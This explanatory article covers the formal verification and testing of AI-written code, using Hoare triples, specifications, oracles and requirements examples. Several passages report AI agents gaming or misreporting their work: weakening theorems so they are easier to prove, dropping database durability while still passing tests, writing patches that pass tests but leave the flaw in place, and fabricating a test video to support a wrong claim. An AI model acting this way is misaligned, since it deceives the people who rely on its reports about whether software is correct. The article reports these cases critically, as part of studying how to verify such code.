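# Formal verification of AI-written code: specifications, unit tests and proofs down to the hardware

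## Tests, specifications and proofs: the background

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification on every input the specification covers. The idea is nearly as old as the electronic computer. Leroy (2021), in *How can we reason about software?*, traces it to three papers, by Alan Turing in 1949, Robert Floyd in 1967 and C. A. R. Hoare in 1969. For decades afterwards, few people outside research practised it, because a proof usually took far more work than the program itself. AI systems have changed that, since they write proofs that a computer can check as well as much of the world's new software. Anyone who relies on such software, or who hears a vendor call it "formally verified", needs to know what such a proof is and how it differs from ordinary testing.

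### One function, tested and specified

Suppose a bank asks an AI system for a function `transfer(from, to, amount)` that moves money between two accounts. The simplest version has two lines:

```
transfer(from, to, amount):
    balance[from] := balance[from] - amount
    balance[to]   := balance[to] + amount
```

Here `balance` is a table with each account's balance in whole pence, and `:=` means "becomes".

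Programmers mostly check code like this by running it. In a unit test, the programmer runs one small part of a program on a chosen input and compares the result with an expected one. A unit test for `transfer` might look like this:

```
balance[alice] := 100
balance[bob]   := 20
transfer(alice, bob, 30)
check balance[alice] == 70
check balance[bob]   == 50
```

The test gives Alice 100 and Bob 20, moves 30 from Alice to Bob, and checks that Alice ends with 70 and Bob with 50. If it passes, the function works for those two accounts, those balances and that amount. The programmer then tries a few more cases and, if they pass too, starts to trust the function. Hoare wrote in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (1969) that after a program seems to work on enough example cases, the programmer "believes that it will always work". Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*,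 says that testing makes "exists" claims (there is an input on which the program does this), while formal verification makes "forall" claims (the program does this on every input).

A claim about all inputs needs a general statement of what the right result is. That statement is the specification: a precise statement, in a formal language, of what a program must do under stated conditions. For a single function it usually comes in two parts. The precondition is what must hold before the code runs, and the postcondition is what the code then guarantees afterwards. For `transfer`, with the keyword `requires` for the precondition and `ensures` for the postcondition:

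```
requires  from != to
requires  0 <= amount <= balance[from]
ensures   balance[from] == old(balance[from]) - amount
ensures   balance[to]   == old(balance[to]) + amount
ensures   balance[from] >= 0
```

The word `old` marks a value from before the function ran. If the two accounts are different, the amount is not negative and the paying account holds at least that amount, the function must lower the paying account's balance by exactly the amount, raise the receiving account's balance by exactly the amount, and leave the paying account not overdrawn. The specification covers every pair of accounts and every permitted amount, rather than just Alice, Bob and the figure 30, and it leaves open how the function works. If a caller breaks the precondition, for example by trying to send more than the account holds, the specification puts no limit on what happens next.

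### The Hoare triple

The link between a specification and a piece of code has a standard notation, the Hoare triple:

$$\{P\}\; C\; \{Q\}$$

$P$ is the precondition, $C$ the code and $Q$ the postcondition. The triple means that if $P$ is true before $C$ runs, and $C$ finishes, then $Q$ is true afterwards. (Hoare himself put the braces around the program, as the lecture slides *Hoare Logic* point out, so older texts look different.)

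What made the notation useful was a small set of rules for proving triples from the text of a program, without running it. The rule for assignment works backwards. If a fact is to hold of $x$ after the line $x := f$, the same fact must hold of $f$ before it. That is enough to prove `transfer` correct by hand. Write $a$ and $b$ for the balances of the paying and receiving accounts, $m$ for the amount, and $A$ and $B$ for the two starting balances. Two separate letters are safe because the precondition rules out a transfer from an account to itself. The postcondition is then

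$$a = A - m, \quad b = B + m, \quad a \ge 0.$$

The last line of the code is $b := b + m$. Replacing $b$ with $b + m$ in the postcondition gives what must be true just before that line: $a = A - m$, $b = B$ and $a \ge 0$. The line before it is $a := a - m$. Replacing $a$ with $a - m$ in that condition gives what must be true at the start: $a = A$, $b = B$ and $m \le a$. The first two hold because $A$ and $B$ are by definition the starting balances, and the third is part of the precondition. Another of Hoare's rules joins the two lines into one program, which completes the proof.

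The proof did not use the condition $0 \le m$, so it would still be valid if someone deleted that condition. The function would then accept an amount of −30, which would take 30 out of the "receiving" account and give it to the caller. The missing condition can't be derived from logic alone, so someone who knows what the bank wants has to supply it.

Proving a loop correct also requires a loop invariant, a fact that is true when the loop starts and remains true after each pass. Hoare's example divides $x$ by $y$ by repeated subtraction. The program sets the remainder $r$ to $x$ and the quotient $q$ to 0, then subtracts $y$ from $r$ and adds 1 to $q$ as long as $y \le r$. The invariant is $x = r + y \times q$. It holds at the start, and each pass preserves it because $r$ decreases by $y$ while $y \times q$ increases by $y$. When the loop stops, the invariant still holds and the remainder is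 smaller than $y$, as division requires.

A Hoare triple covers only runs that finish. If $y$ is 0, the program keeps subtracting 0 forever, but Hoare's theorem about it is still true, even with no precondition on $y$. Similarly, a `transfer` that hung on every call would satisfy the triple above. Computer scientists call this partial correctness. Total correctness also requires a proof that the program finishes, so a reader of any claim about a verified program should find out which of the two was proved.

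### Solvers and proof assistants

Hoare's proof for the division program takes twelve lines, and he called it "excessively tedious". For larger programs, people need a computer to do most of the proving, and there are two families of tools for this.

Dafny and Verus belong to the automatic family. Dafny is a programming language with specifications built in. Its verifier runs as part of the compiler, as the Dafny reference manual explains, and programmers respond to its errors much as they respond to a type checker's. Verus adds the same kind of specification to Rust, a widely used language for low-level software. Both tools translate the program and its specification into logical formulas for Z3, a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, which searches for a proof without human help.

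The Verus guide illustrates this with a function `octuple`, which multiplies an 8-bit integer by eight by doubling it three times. An 8-bit integer must lie between −128 and 127, so Verus rejects the function because doubling 100, for example, would give 200. With a precondition that keeps the input between −64 and 63, the first doubling passes and the second fails. Verus accepts all three only when the input is limited to between −16 and 15. If `transfer` kept its balances in fixed-width integers, Verus would reject it for the same reason, since a large payment could push the receiving balance past the maximum. The hand proof above missed this because it treated balances as ordinary whole numbers. Hoare had already seen the problem. On overflow, a machine may produce no result, stick at its largest number or wrap round to zero, and a proof that relies on one of these conventions may fail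 on a machine that follows another.

Without a postcondition on `octuple`, Verus cannot prove that `octuple(10)` is 80, although it is. Verus checks each function separately, and when it checks code that calls a function, it uses only that function's specification and ignores the body. This keeps each proof small, but a mistake in a specification carries over into the proofs of all the code that calls the function.

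The solver Z3 can often prove simple arithmetic facts without help, but it usually cannot carry out a proof by induction unless the programmer sets one up, and users must often write the loop invariants themselves. The Dafny paper *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) says that most developers have never learned the logic needed to write these annotations, and it offers a tool in which a large language model proposes them. Verus has a command, `assume`, that makes the solver accept a fact without proof, and programmers use it as a placeholder while they work. A finished proof should contain no `assume`, because after `assume(false)` the solver will accept that 2 + 2 = 5.

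Lean, Rocq (until recently called Coq) and Isabelle are proof assistants. A person or an AI system writes the proof in a formal language, with some automation for the routine steps. A small program called a proof checker then accepts the proof only if every step follows the rules of its logic. The design goes back to Automath, which Nicolaas de Bruijn built in 1967. Its attraction is that users have to trust very little. Leo de Moura, who created Lean, told Lorica (2026), in *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?*, that Lean is a big piece of code but that only its kernel, the part that checks proofs, matters for believing a result. Users can also export a Lean proof and run it through independently written checkers, two of which now have correctness proofs. Dafny and Verus ordinarily take Z3's answer as final, so both the whole solver and the translation from program to formula have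 to be correct.

Proof assistants can express more than SMT solvers, but they have required far more human labour. According to Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, a 2025 essay from the formal methods company, an SMT solver handles only questions in a simple logical language, which makes it predictable enough for Amazon to run one a billion times a day on the access controls of its cloud storage. Proof assistants can express nearly any mathematics, but for most of their history the proofs took years of tedious work by very few people.

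### Why the subject has become pressing

Hoare predicted in 1969 that program proofs would not become widespread until much more powerful techniques arrived. He was right, because for nearly all software, proofs cost more than living with the bugs. The proofs for CompCert, a C compiler verified in Rocq, have eight times as many lines as the compiler itself. Verifying the seL4 operating system kernel, which has 8,700 lines of C, took 200,000 lines of proof and 20 person-years, or about half a working day per line of code.

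AI has very quickly reduced the work needed to produce formal proofs. In the Galois experiment of 2025, the coding agent Claude Code wrote a proof, ran Lean, read the error messages and tried again until Lean accepted the result. It got about halfway through formalising one research paper, and according to the essay on the experiment, an expert would probably have been faster alone. By February 2026, a developer of the CertiRocq compiler had seen a newer model finish a 7,800-line correctness proof in about four days. A similar proof had taken its author several months by hand, according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs*, an April 2026 essay. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (September 2026) presents 13 million lines of Lean that Claude wrote in 11 days, largely without human direction. That was pure mathematics, but large proofs about working software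 followed within weeks. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) covers security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. In *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini*, Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026) report a proof of the messaging app's core cryptographic protections down to machine instructions.

The need for verification has grown along with the supply. An AI agent can produce code faster than any team can read it, and human review used to catch what the tests missed. Keles guesses that AI has multiplied the volume of software perhaps tenfold and the volume of "formally verified" software perhaps a thousandfold. If these guesses are even roughly right, the small community of specialists who used to scrutinise each verified system cannot keep up with the new ones.

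The computer scientist Martin Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction*, a blog post from December of that year, that AI would bring formal verification into the mainstream. A language model's invented answers are a serious problem in a legal brief or a medical summary, where somebody has to catch them, but they hardly matter in a formal proof, because the checker rejects the proof and the model tries again. People could then stop reading AI-written code, just as they do not read the machine code that a compiler produces. As proving becomes automatic, Kleppmann wrote, the challenge moves to defining the specification correctly, that is, to knowing whether the properties in the proof are the ones that people cared about. He expected AI to help there too, by translating between formal and natural language, and thought that losing something in translation "seems like a manageable risk".

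Kleppmann was right that the cost would fall. It is much less clear whether the remaining risk is manageable. A checker protects against a false proof of a given statement, but not against a model changing the statement, and *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* warns that language models sometimes silently weaken a theorem to make it easier to prove. The Galois formalisation had a related difficulty, because more than 60 per cent of its Lean code consisted of definitions. No checker can certify that definitions are the right ones, and auditing them all would have been very arduous.

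Tolmach and Klaus (2026), writing for a company that sells verification, explain in *The proof is in the spec* that an accepted proof establishes only that a theorem follows from certain definitions and axioms. Proof checking cannot show whether those definitions match the software that runs, or whether the theorem is what anyone wanted. A bank could have a valid proof about `transfer` and still run a different version of the function, or one that accepts a payment of −30.

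## What passing unit tests does and does not show

When the unit test with Alice, Bob and 30 pence passes, the bank infers that `transfer` will work for all its customers. Whether that inference is safe depends on how many inputs the tests cover, where the expected results come from, and which effects of the code the tests check. It also depends on who wrote the tests, because an AI system that writes code often writes its tests too.

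### How far a finite number of runs reaches

Suppose a tester draws $n$ inputs at random from the same mix of inputs that the software will meet in use, and suppose the code fails on a fraction $p$ of that mix. The chance that all $n$ tests pass is $(1-p)^n$. To find the largest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean run, set this chance to 5 per cent:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

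The approximation holds because $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small. So after $n$ random tests without a failure, the tester can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about $3/n$. A thousand clean tests give a bound of 0.3 per cent, and a million give three in a million. Software that processes ten million bank transfers a day could pass the million tests and still get 30 transfers wrong every day.

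In *claude c compiler*, Regehr tested a C compiler written by Claude on random C programs generated by YARPGen. After 11 bug fixes, the compiler produced no wrong machine code in an overnight run of around 200,000 programs, or in a similar run with another generator, Csmith. Applied to the first run, the formula puts the failure rate below about one in 67,000, but only for the kind of program that YARPGen generates. Programs that people write may use features that YARPGen never produces, and the formula gives no bound for those. The formula also doesn't apply to ordinary unit tests, because programmers choose those inputs by hand.

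Choosing test inputs by hand can work better than choosing them at random. For example, a function that returns the absolute value of a 32-bit integer has $2^{32}$ possible inputs, about 4.3 billion. The lowest, $-2^{31}$, has no positive counterpart that fits in 32 bits, so a careless implementation fails on that one input. A million random tests would have about a 0.02 per cent chance of finding the bug, and raising that chance to 95 per cent would take about 13 billion tests. An experienced programmer tries the lowest integer first and finds the bug at once. A computer could also test every input, which would take about 72 minutes at a million tests a second. If the function took two such integers, this would take about 585,000 years.

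Many rare bugs are in places where no programmer thinks to look. CPython, the program that runs almost all Python code, has had decades of testing and heavy use. In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) had AI agents copy its functions into Lean and prove theorems about the copies. This forces the agents to state what happens in every odd case, such as when an object changes a dictionary while Python is searching it. By publication, the work had covered about 16 per cent of CPython and produced 418 bug reports. Most of the bugs were small, but about 55 let ordinary Python code crash the interpreter or corrupt memory.

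Anthropic has used random testing and proof side by side. In the project that produced the proofs for 123 libraries, Claude wrote an interpreter for a subset of Python, with a Verus proof that it behaves as CPython does. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, the team also ran more than 1.7 million random Python programs through both interpreters. The results matched for 99.95 per cent of them, and the mismatches were known edge cases. OpenNET also reports that work on the library proofs exposed hundreds of bugs that earlier random testing had missed, and that, according to Anthropic, some bugs had gone unnoticed for years. However, a proof can expose a bug only if the bug contradicts the specification, so it can miss errors in behaviour that the specification leaves open.

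Adding more tests does help to catch wrong programs. HumanEval, a set of 164 small Python problems from 2021, was for some years the standard measure of how well language models write code. In 2023 the EvalPlus project added a test suite that Emergence AI's *VCG* describes as about 80 times larger. Liu and colleagues, who built EvalPlus, found that the larger suite cut the measured success rates of the models of the time by up to 29 per cent, because many of the programs that had passed the original tests were wrong.

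### The oracle problem

A test oracle is whatever decides whether a program's output on a test is right. In a unit test of `transfer`, the oracle is the expected result that someone typed in, such as 70 for Alice and 50 for Bob. A programmer who wants to run a million random tests can't type in a million expected results, so they need another way to recognise right answers. The difficulty of finding an oracle is called the oracle problem.

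Fuzzing avoids the problem by looking only for behaviour that would be wrong in any program, such as crashes and memory errors. A fuzzer runs the program on huge numbers of random or slightly altered inputs and checks for these failures. Because the checks don't depend on what the program is for, they would miss a `transfer` that took 30 from Alice and gave Bob 20.

For some tasks, a second program can serve as the oracle. *Finding Bugs* (matklad, 2026) recommends writing a simple, slow version of an algorithm and comparing its answers with those of the fast version. The example is a bug in Rust's `regex` library, which searches text for patterns. The pattern `.abb|b` matches either any character followed by "abb", or a "b" alone. In the text "zabb" the first match is the whole text, but an older version of the library returned only "b". The bug caused no crash, and another programmer who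 had fuzzed the library without an oracle had not found it. matklad's small fuzzer found a different bug in that version and then this one. He concedes that the argument is weak because he knew what he was looking for, though he had not known about the other bug.

Most business software has no second version to compare with, but property-based testing doesn't need one. The programmer states a rule that every correct output must obey, and a testing library generates inputs and searches for one whose output breaks the rule. For `transfer`, the rule might be that the two balances add up to the same total before and after. This rule would catch the version that gives Bob 20 regardless of the amounts.

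A rule of this kind is only a partial oracle, because incorrect code can also satisfy it. *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing* (Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues) illustrates the method with a sorting function and the rule that no number in the result may be larger than the next one. A function that always returned an empty list would obey that rule, so the programmer must also require the result to contain the same numbers as the input. Likewise, a `transfer` function that did nothing would satisfy the rule that the total stays unchanged.

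Language models are fairly good at guessing such rules from a function's name, its documentation and the way other code calls it. Maaz and colleagues built an agent that reads a Python package, proposes rules, writes tests for them and reports the failures it judges to be real bugs. Using Claude Opus 4.1, a 2025 model, the agent produced 984 bug reports on more than 100 popular packages. The researchers checked 50 of the reports and judged 56 per cent to be real bugs and 32 per cent to be worth reporting. When they had the model score its own reports, 86 per cent of the top-scoring ones were real bugs. One of the bugs was in NumPy, the main numerical library for Python, where a function that draws samples from a distribution with only positive values sometimes returned negative ones.

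When code rests on an unstated assumption, only the maintainers can decide which property is the right one to test, as Maaz and colleagues point out. The agent also reported that `easter()`, a function in the package python-dateutil, returned dates that were not Sundays for some years in the Julian calendar. This looked like a clear bug, because Easter is always a Sunday. The maintainers replied that they intended the behaviour, which comes from a difference between calendar systems.

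Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) gives an idea of how useful a good oracle is. A logic bug is one in which software breaks a rule that should always hold, usually without crashing. Pogorelec (2026) describes the design in *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws in macOS, Linux*. The researchers collected 21 logic bugs, disclosed between 2016 and 2026, in the database SQLite, an image library and two compression libraries. They gave Claude Mythos 5 the source code from before the fix and had it try each of four methods three times per bug. The model could submit up to 1,000 inputs per run, and a run succeeded if any input made the old and repaired versions behave differently. In half of the trials, the model also received the rule that the code broke.

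| Method | Bugs found from the code alone (of 21) | Bugs found when given the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Code review: the model reads the code as an agent and looks for flaws | 11 | 20 |
| Informal proof: the model tries to prove the code correct in prose, and a step that fails points to a bug | 8 | 21 |
| Fuzzing with help from the model | 0 | 1 |
| Symbolic execution: a tool works out by logic which inputs reach each part of the code | 0 | 2 confirmed by the tool |

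Telling the model the rule nearly doubled the score of code review and more than doubled that of informal proof. So for about half of these bugs, the hard part was knowing what the code was supposed to do. Fuzzing gained almost nothing, since even with the rule, it must still happen to generate an input that breaks it. In the symbolic execution trials, the model spotted 13 bugs while reading the code, and the tool confirmed two. None of the four methods is formal verification, because no proof checker examined the informal proofs.

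Models are getting better at working out the rules for themselves. Pogorelec reports that, in code review without hints, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one of the 21 bugs, Claude Opus 4.5 found five and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15. Some of the bugs had been public for years, so a model could have seen them in training. But memory cannot explain everything the models found, because the same runs turned up 316 other bugs, 127 of them new, according to Faisal (2026) in *Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler*.

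### When the model writes both the code and the tests

The model that writes the code often writes its tests too. Suppose the bank asks for a function that can "transfer 30 from Alice to Bob" and means 30 pounds. The balances are in pence, and the model assumes the amount is too. It writes a test in which Alice starts with 10,000 pence and ends with 9,970, and the test passes. A tester who knew what the bank meant would have expected 7,000. Further tests from the same model would repeat the mistake, so a million of them could pass without exposing it. The $3/n$ bound would then describe how often the code departs from the model's misreading of the request.

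Code can also fit the tests without doing the job. These two lines pass the original unit test for `transfer`:

```
balance[from] := 70
balance[to]   := 50
```

Few models would write anything so crude, but subtler versions turn up in serious work. For *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet of the password-manager company 1Password asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to repair six serious security holes in real software. They counted a repair as successful if it closed every known line of attack without wrongly changing what the software did. Few repairs met that standard. Some closed only part of the hole, and some added fragile checks that passed the tests but left the root cause in place.

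Telling a model to test more carefully seems to achieve little. In *How well do agents use test/verification techniques?*, the blogger danluu had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol write a program for the compression format Zstandard under 26 instructions, including "Use test-driven development" (writing the tests before the code), "Use Lean 4" and, as a joke, "Make no mistakes". danluu ran each instruction about 80 times at each of two effort levels and scored it by the share of runs that passed every hidden test. No instruction stood out, and runs with no extra instruction did well above average.

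When told to use formal methods, the agents mostly proved irrelevant properties. When told to use property-based testing, they often generated inputs so random that the program rejected them. In a test of a feature that reads four streams of data, an agent supplied four identical streams, so the test could not reveal whether the program had mixed them up. The experiment measured what agents do after a one-line instruction from someone with no expertise in testing, which is how many people use them. It is much weaker evidence of what the techniques can do when someone skilled uses them. Agents did reasonably well with danluu's own instructions, which were written to steer them away from these habits.

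Tests written independently of the code avoid the shared misreading, but they can still miss errors. SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark, takes real bug reports from popular Python projects and grades a model's repairs with tests written by the projects' developers. Wang, Pradel and Liu audited it in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025). About 8 per cent of the repairs counted as correct failed other tests by the same developers that the benchmark did not run. Nearly 30 per cent behaved differently from the developers' own repair on some input, although such a difference is not always an error.

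In 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked maintainers of some of the software projects in the SWE-bench benchmark whether they would accept AI-written repairs that had passed its tests. They would have rejected roughly half, even after METR allowed for inconsistency in their judgements. Some of their objections were about the quality of the code rather than its behaviour, so the result does not show that half of the repairs were wrong. The repairs were also written by models from 2024 and 2025, which are much weaker than today's. Benchmark tests can also be too strict. OpenAI examined 138 SWE-bench problems that its models often failed and found faults in the tests or the problem description in more than half of them. For example, some tests required a detail that the description never mentioned.

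### Effects that the tests do not observe

A test checks only what its author thought to check. Lorica (2026), in *Maybe we’ve been thinking about verification backwards*, describes a coding agent that made a database six times faster by quietly dropping the requirement to store the data. The resulting database was useless, but it still passed its tests.

The obvious test of a database writes a record, reads it back and compares the two. A database that keeps everything in working memory passes this test, and it is much faster than one that waits for the disk to confirm each write, but it loses its records when the machine loses power. The test can't detect this unless the tester cuts the power, or simulates doing so, and looks for the record after a restart. People who buy a database take its durability so much for granted that they may not think to test for it or to include it in the agent's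 instructions.

The same can happen with `transfer`. A version with a third line, `balance[carol] := 0`, would pass the unit test, which checks only Alice's and Bob's balances. So would a version that sent each customer's balance to an outside server. Ordinary unit tests also make one call at a time. If two payments of 30 from Alice's account run at the same moment, both may read her balance as 100 and write back 70, so she pays out 60 but her balance falls by only 30. The test with Alice and Bob would pass every time, because the error occurs only when two calls overlap in this way.

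Unit tests often replace outside systems with stand-ins called mocks. A test of a payment function might use a fake card network that always replies "approved". This makes the test fast and repeatable, but it doesn't show what happens when the real network is slow or refuses the payment. Agents tend to overuse mocks. danluu quotes the programmer Gary Bernhardt, who complains that agents base their testing on "naive dreams of excessive mocking".

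### What testing does well

Despite these gaps, testing still finds bugs that other methods miss. In *Fuzzers vs. AI*, Samuel Groß (2026), of Google's security team Project Zero, compares two tools that search for security holes in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. One is a fuzzer called Fuzzilli, and the other, BigSleep, is based on a language model. Over six months, BigSleep found 45 vulnerabilities and Fuzzilli found 37. Only about a quarter of the bugs overlapped, though that count tends to understate the overlap, and separate experiments put it at roughly 60 per cent. Even with a 60 per cent overlap, a team that gave up its fuzzer would miss a good share of the bugs. However, V8 suits fuzzing unusually well because a memory error there is plainly a bug. Fuzzing did so badly on Anthropic's logic bugs partly because they give no such signal.

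Fuzz tests can also be a starting point for proofs. The proofs for 123 libraries extend existing fuzz tests to every input up to a size limit. However, *Pre-QED* (2026) shows that such a proof covers only one way of using a library and can hold even when the library has bugs.

A failed test is also easy for a person to confirm. Keles writes that hearing a system is formally verified gives him little confidence in it, but when someone reports a bug, he is fairly sure it exists. A bug report contains an input and a wrong output, so anyone can check it by running the program. A model's opinion that code is faulty, with no test to support it, is much weaker evidence. Mahon (2026), in *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It*, asked several models to repeatedly find and repair bugs without any test to guide them. The models consistently claimed to find bugs in programs that had none, and they damaged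 correct programs at a higher rate than they repaired faulty ones. They often ended up endlessly adding and removing the same changes. Requiring a failing test before each repair would prevent much of this.

The person does have to run the test themselves, however. *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, by danluu, describes an agent that had to find the change that had introduced a user interface bug. The agent named a change and reported that a test had confirmed it. Asked for evidence, it produced a convincing video of the feature working before the change and failing after it. When danluu tried both versions by hand, the bug did not behave as the video showed. The agent had built an artificial browser environment to fake the failure. The next change it named was the right one.

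A test runs the real system, including the parts that a proof assumes to be correct. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (jmason, 2026) quotes a programmer who used Claude to attack a program that had been verified in Lean. The program's own code produced no memory errors in 105 million runs, but the runs exposed two bugs. One was a memory error in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program needs to run, which the proof had assumed to be correct. The other let an attacker make the program stop responding, which the proof had not ruled out because nobody had written a specification that did.

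## Turning a request into a specification

People usually ask for software in ordinary language, and their requests leave out much of their intent, which is what they want the software to do. Before anyone can prove anything about the software, somebody has to turn that intent into a specification, and increasingly an AI system does this. Translating the request into a formula may lose more of that intent. Even a specification that matches the request exactly can fail in use if it depends on a false assumption about the world.

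### Two readings of "remove duplicates"

*Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) shows how ambiguous a short request can be with the example of asking an AI system to remove duplicates from a list of integers. For [1,2,3,2,4], this could mean keeping one copy of each number, which gives [1,2,3,4], or removing every number that appears more than once, which gives [1,3,4]. A human colleague might ask which one the person wants. A language model typically picks the first reading and writes a one-line function for it, which looks right to anyone who doesn't test it on a list with repeated numbers.

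A postcondition settles the question. Let `count(x, list)` be the number of times that `x` appears in a list, and read `forall x ::` as "for every integer x":

```
// keep one copy of each number: [1,2,3,4]
ensures forall x ::
  count(x, result) == (if count(x, numbers) >= 1 then 1 else 0)

// drop every number that repeats: [1,3,4]
ensures forall x ::
  count(x, result) == (if count(x, numbers) == 1 then 1 else 0)
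```

The number 2 appears twice in the input, so the first postcondition requires one 2 in the result and the second requires none. The formulas differ by a single character, which a reviewer could miss.

Both formulas also leave the order unspecified. The first accepts [4,3,2,1] and also [1,3,2,4], which a program returns if it keeps the last copy of each number instead of the first. Whether the order matters depends on what the list is for, and the person who asked may never have thought about it.

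Lahiri's own two-line postcondition for the second reading has a different gap. It requires every number in the result to appear exactly once in the input, and every number that appears exactly once in the input to be in the result. A result of [1,1,3,4] passes both checks, although it repeats the 1.

Incomplete requests cause a large share of the bugs in AI-written code. *Guiding Human Validation of LLM-Generated Code via Verifiable Literate Programming* (Yuan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) examined about 200 bugs each from DeepSeek V4 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, in programs the models wrote for 148 hard benchmark tasks. More than four in five bugs were visible in a plain-language description of what the program did. Of those visible bugs, 44 to 47 per cent came from requests that left something open. For example, a program might filter out records the user expected to keep, or return a default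 value where the user expected an error message.

### Requirements are about the world

Lists of numbers exist only inside the computer, but most software has a purpose outside it. In "Four dark corners of requirements engineering" (1997), Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson explained how a specification relates to such a purpose. Zave writes that the only thing that matters for requirements is the environment, meaning the part of the world in which the software will operate.

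A requirement $R$ is a condition that someone wants to hold in the world once the software is in use. Domain knowledge $D$ describes how that part of the world behaves whatever the software does. The specification $S$ describes what the software must do at the points where it meets the world, such as sensors and switches. Software that meets $S$ will achieve its purpose if

$$D,\; S \;\vdash\; R$$

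The symbol $\vdash$ means that $R$ follows logically from $D$ and $S$ alone. Formal verification proves that the program meets $S$. Someone still has to check that $D$ is true and that $R$ follows from $D$ and $S$.

Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, applies the scheme to a lift, writing $E$ where this account has $D$. The requirement is that a rising lift stops at the right floor. The software cannot observe the car's position directly, but it can switch the motor on and off and read a sensor at each floor. Jackson therefore lists some facts about the lift:

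- The car starts to rise within 0.2 seconds of the motor starting.
- A floor's sensor is on while the car is between 8.25 inches below the floor and 0.25 inches above it.
- After the motor stops, a rising car travels another 8 inches.

Jackson derives from these facts that the software must start the motor upwards, wait for the floor's sensor to come on, and switch the motor off. The car then stops a quarter of an inch below the floor.

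Now suppose the machinery wears, and the car needs 12 inches to stop. It ends up 3.75 inches above the floor, and passengers trip over the step. The program still meets its specification, and any proof of that is still valid, but the requirement fails because one of the facts about the lift is no longer true.

Some requirements cannot be met by any software specification. Jackson imagines a customer who wants the lift to cancel a passenger's request if that passenger gets out early. Software can't do this with ordinary lift equipment, because the sensors can't tell one passenger from another.

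A term in a specification can also refer to something other than what its readers assume. During the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, a control panel indicator showed that a valve was shut when it was open. According to Jackson, the indicator was actually showing whether current was flowing in the electromagnet that worked the valve. The specification of `transfer` has a similar weakness. It guarantees that the receiving account's balance rises, but no proof can show that this account belongs to the person Alice means to pay. If she types the wrong account number, the function pays a stranger and still meets its specification.

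### The Warsaw landing of 1993

On 14 September 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320 from Frankfurt landed at Warsaw in heavy rain, ran off the end of the runway and hit an embankment. Two of the 70 people on board, a pilot and a passenger, died. The braking systems behaved as designed, but the pilots could not use them for nine seconds after the first wheels touched the runway.

An A320 slows down with spoilers (panels on the wings that reduce lift), reverse thrust from the engines, and wheel brakes. Spoilers and reverse thrust can be disastrous in the air, so the aircraft's systems release them only when sensor readings indicate that it is on the ground. Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994) gives the exact conditions:

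| System | Condition for use |
|---|---|
| Ground spoilers | Shock absorbers compressed on both main landing gears, or wheels on both turning faster than 72 knots |
| Reverse thrust | Shock absorbers compressed on both main landing gears |
| Wheel brakes | Wheels on both main landing gears turning faster than a set fraction of a speed that the brake computer works out |

The crew had been warned of sudden wind changes, so they flew the approach about 20 knots faster than normal, as the manual advised. They banked to the right against a crosswind, with a tailwind of about 18 knots. The right landing gear touched the runway 770 metres from its start. The wings were still carrying much of the weight, and the left gear did not come down until nine seconds later, 755 metres further on. The pilot had tried the wheel brakes at once, but they had not worked. The spoilers and reverse thrust began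 to operate when the left gear touched, and the wheel brakes about four seconds after that. By then, too little of the 2,800-metre runway remained to stop, and the aircraft ran off the end at 72 knots.

In Zave and Jackson's terms, the requirement was that the pilots could brake whenever the aircraft was on the runway and could not deploy spoilers or reverse thrust in the air. The specification was the set of conditions in the table. The domain knowledge connecting them was that an aircraft on the runway presses down on both main landing gears, or at least spins the wheels on both. This was false for an aircraft rolling on its right wheels, so the requirement failed even though the software met its specification.

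The braking conditions were only part of the cause. The Warsaw commission also found that the crew had overlooked a cockpit display showing a tailwind above the permitted limit, and had not aborted the landing despite touching down so fast and so far along the runway. Water on the runway made the tyres slide, and three of the four main tyres were badly worn. One could defend the software, since the commission treated the first contact as a light touch and placed the full touchdown nine seconds later. But the designers had not allowed for a landing like this one, and a proof that the software met its specification would not have revealed the omission.

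### Asking the user about examples

Most people find it easier to judge an example than a formula. TiCoder, a research tool from Microsoft and two universities, takes advantage of this. As Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024) explain in *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation*, a language model first writes many candidate programs for the same request, along with some tests. TiCoder runs every test on every candidate and looks for the test that divides them most evenly. If $G^+$ is the set of candidates that pass a test and $G^-$ the set that fail it, the test's score is

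$$\frac{\min(|G^+|, |G^-|)}{\max(|G^+|, |G^-|)}$$

Suppose the model writes ten programs for "remove duplicates". Six keep one copy of each number, and four delete every number that appears more than once. The test that [1,2,3,2,4] should give [1,2,3,4] passes on six programs and fails on four, so it scores 4/6. A test on [1,2,3], which all ten programs return unchanged, scores 0. TiCoder therefore asks the user whether the first test is correct. If the user says no, it discards the six programs that pass it. The tests that the user approves remain as a partial specification.

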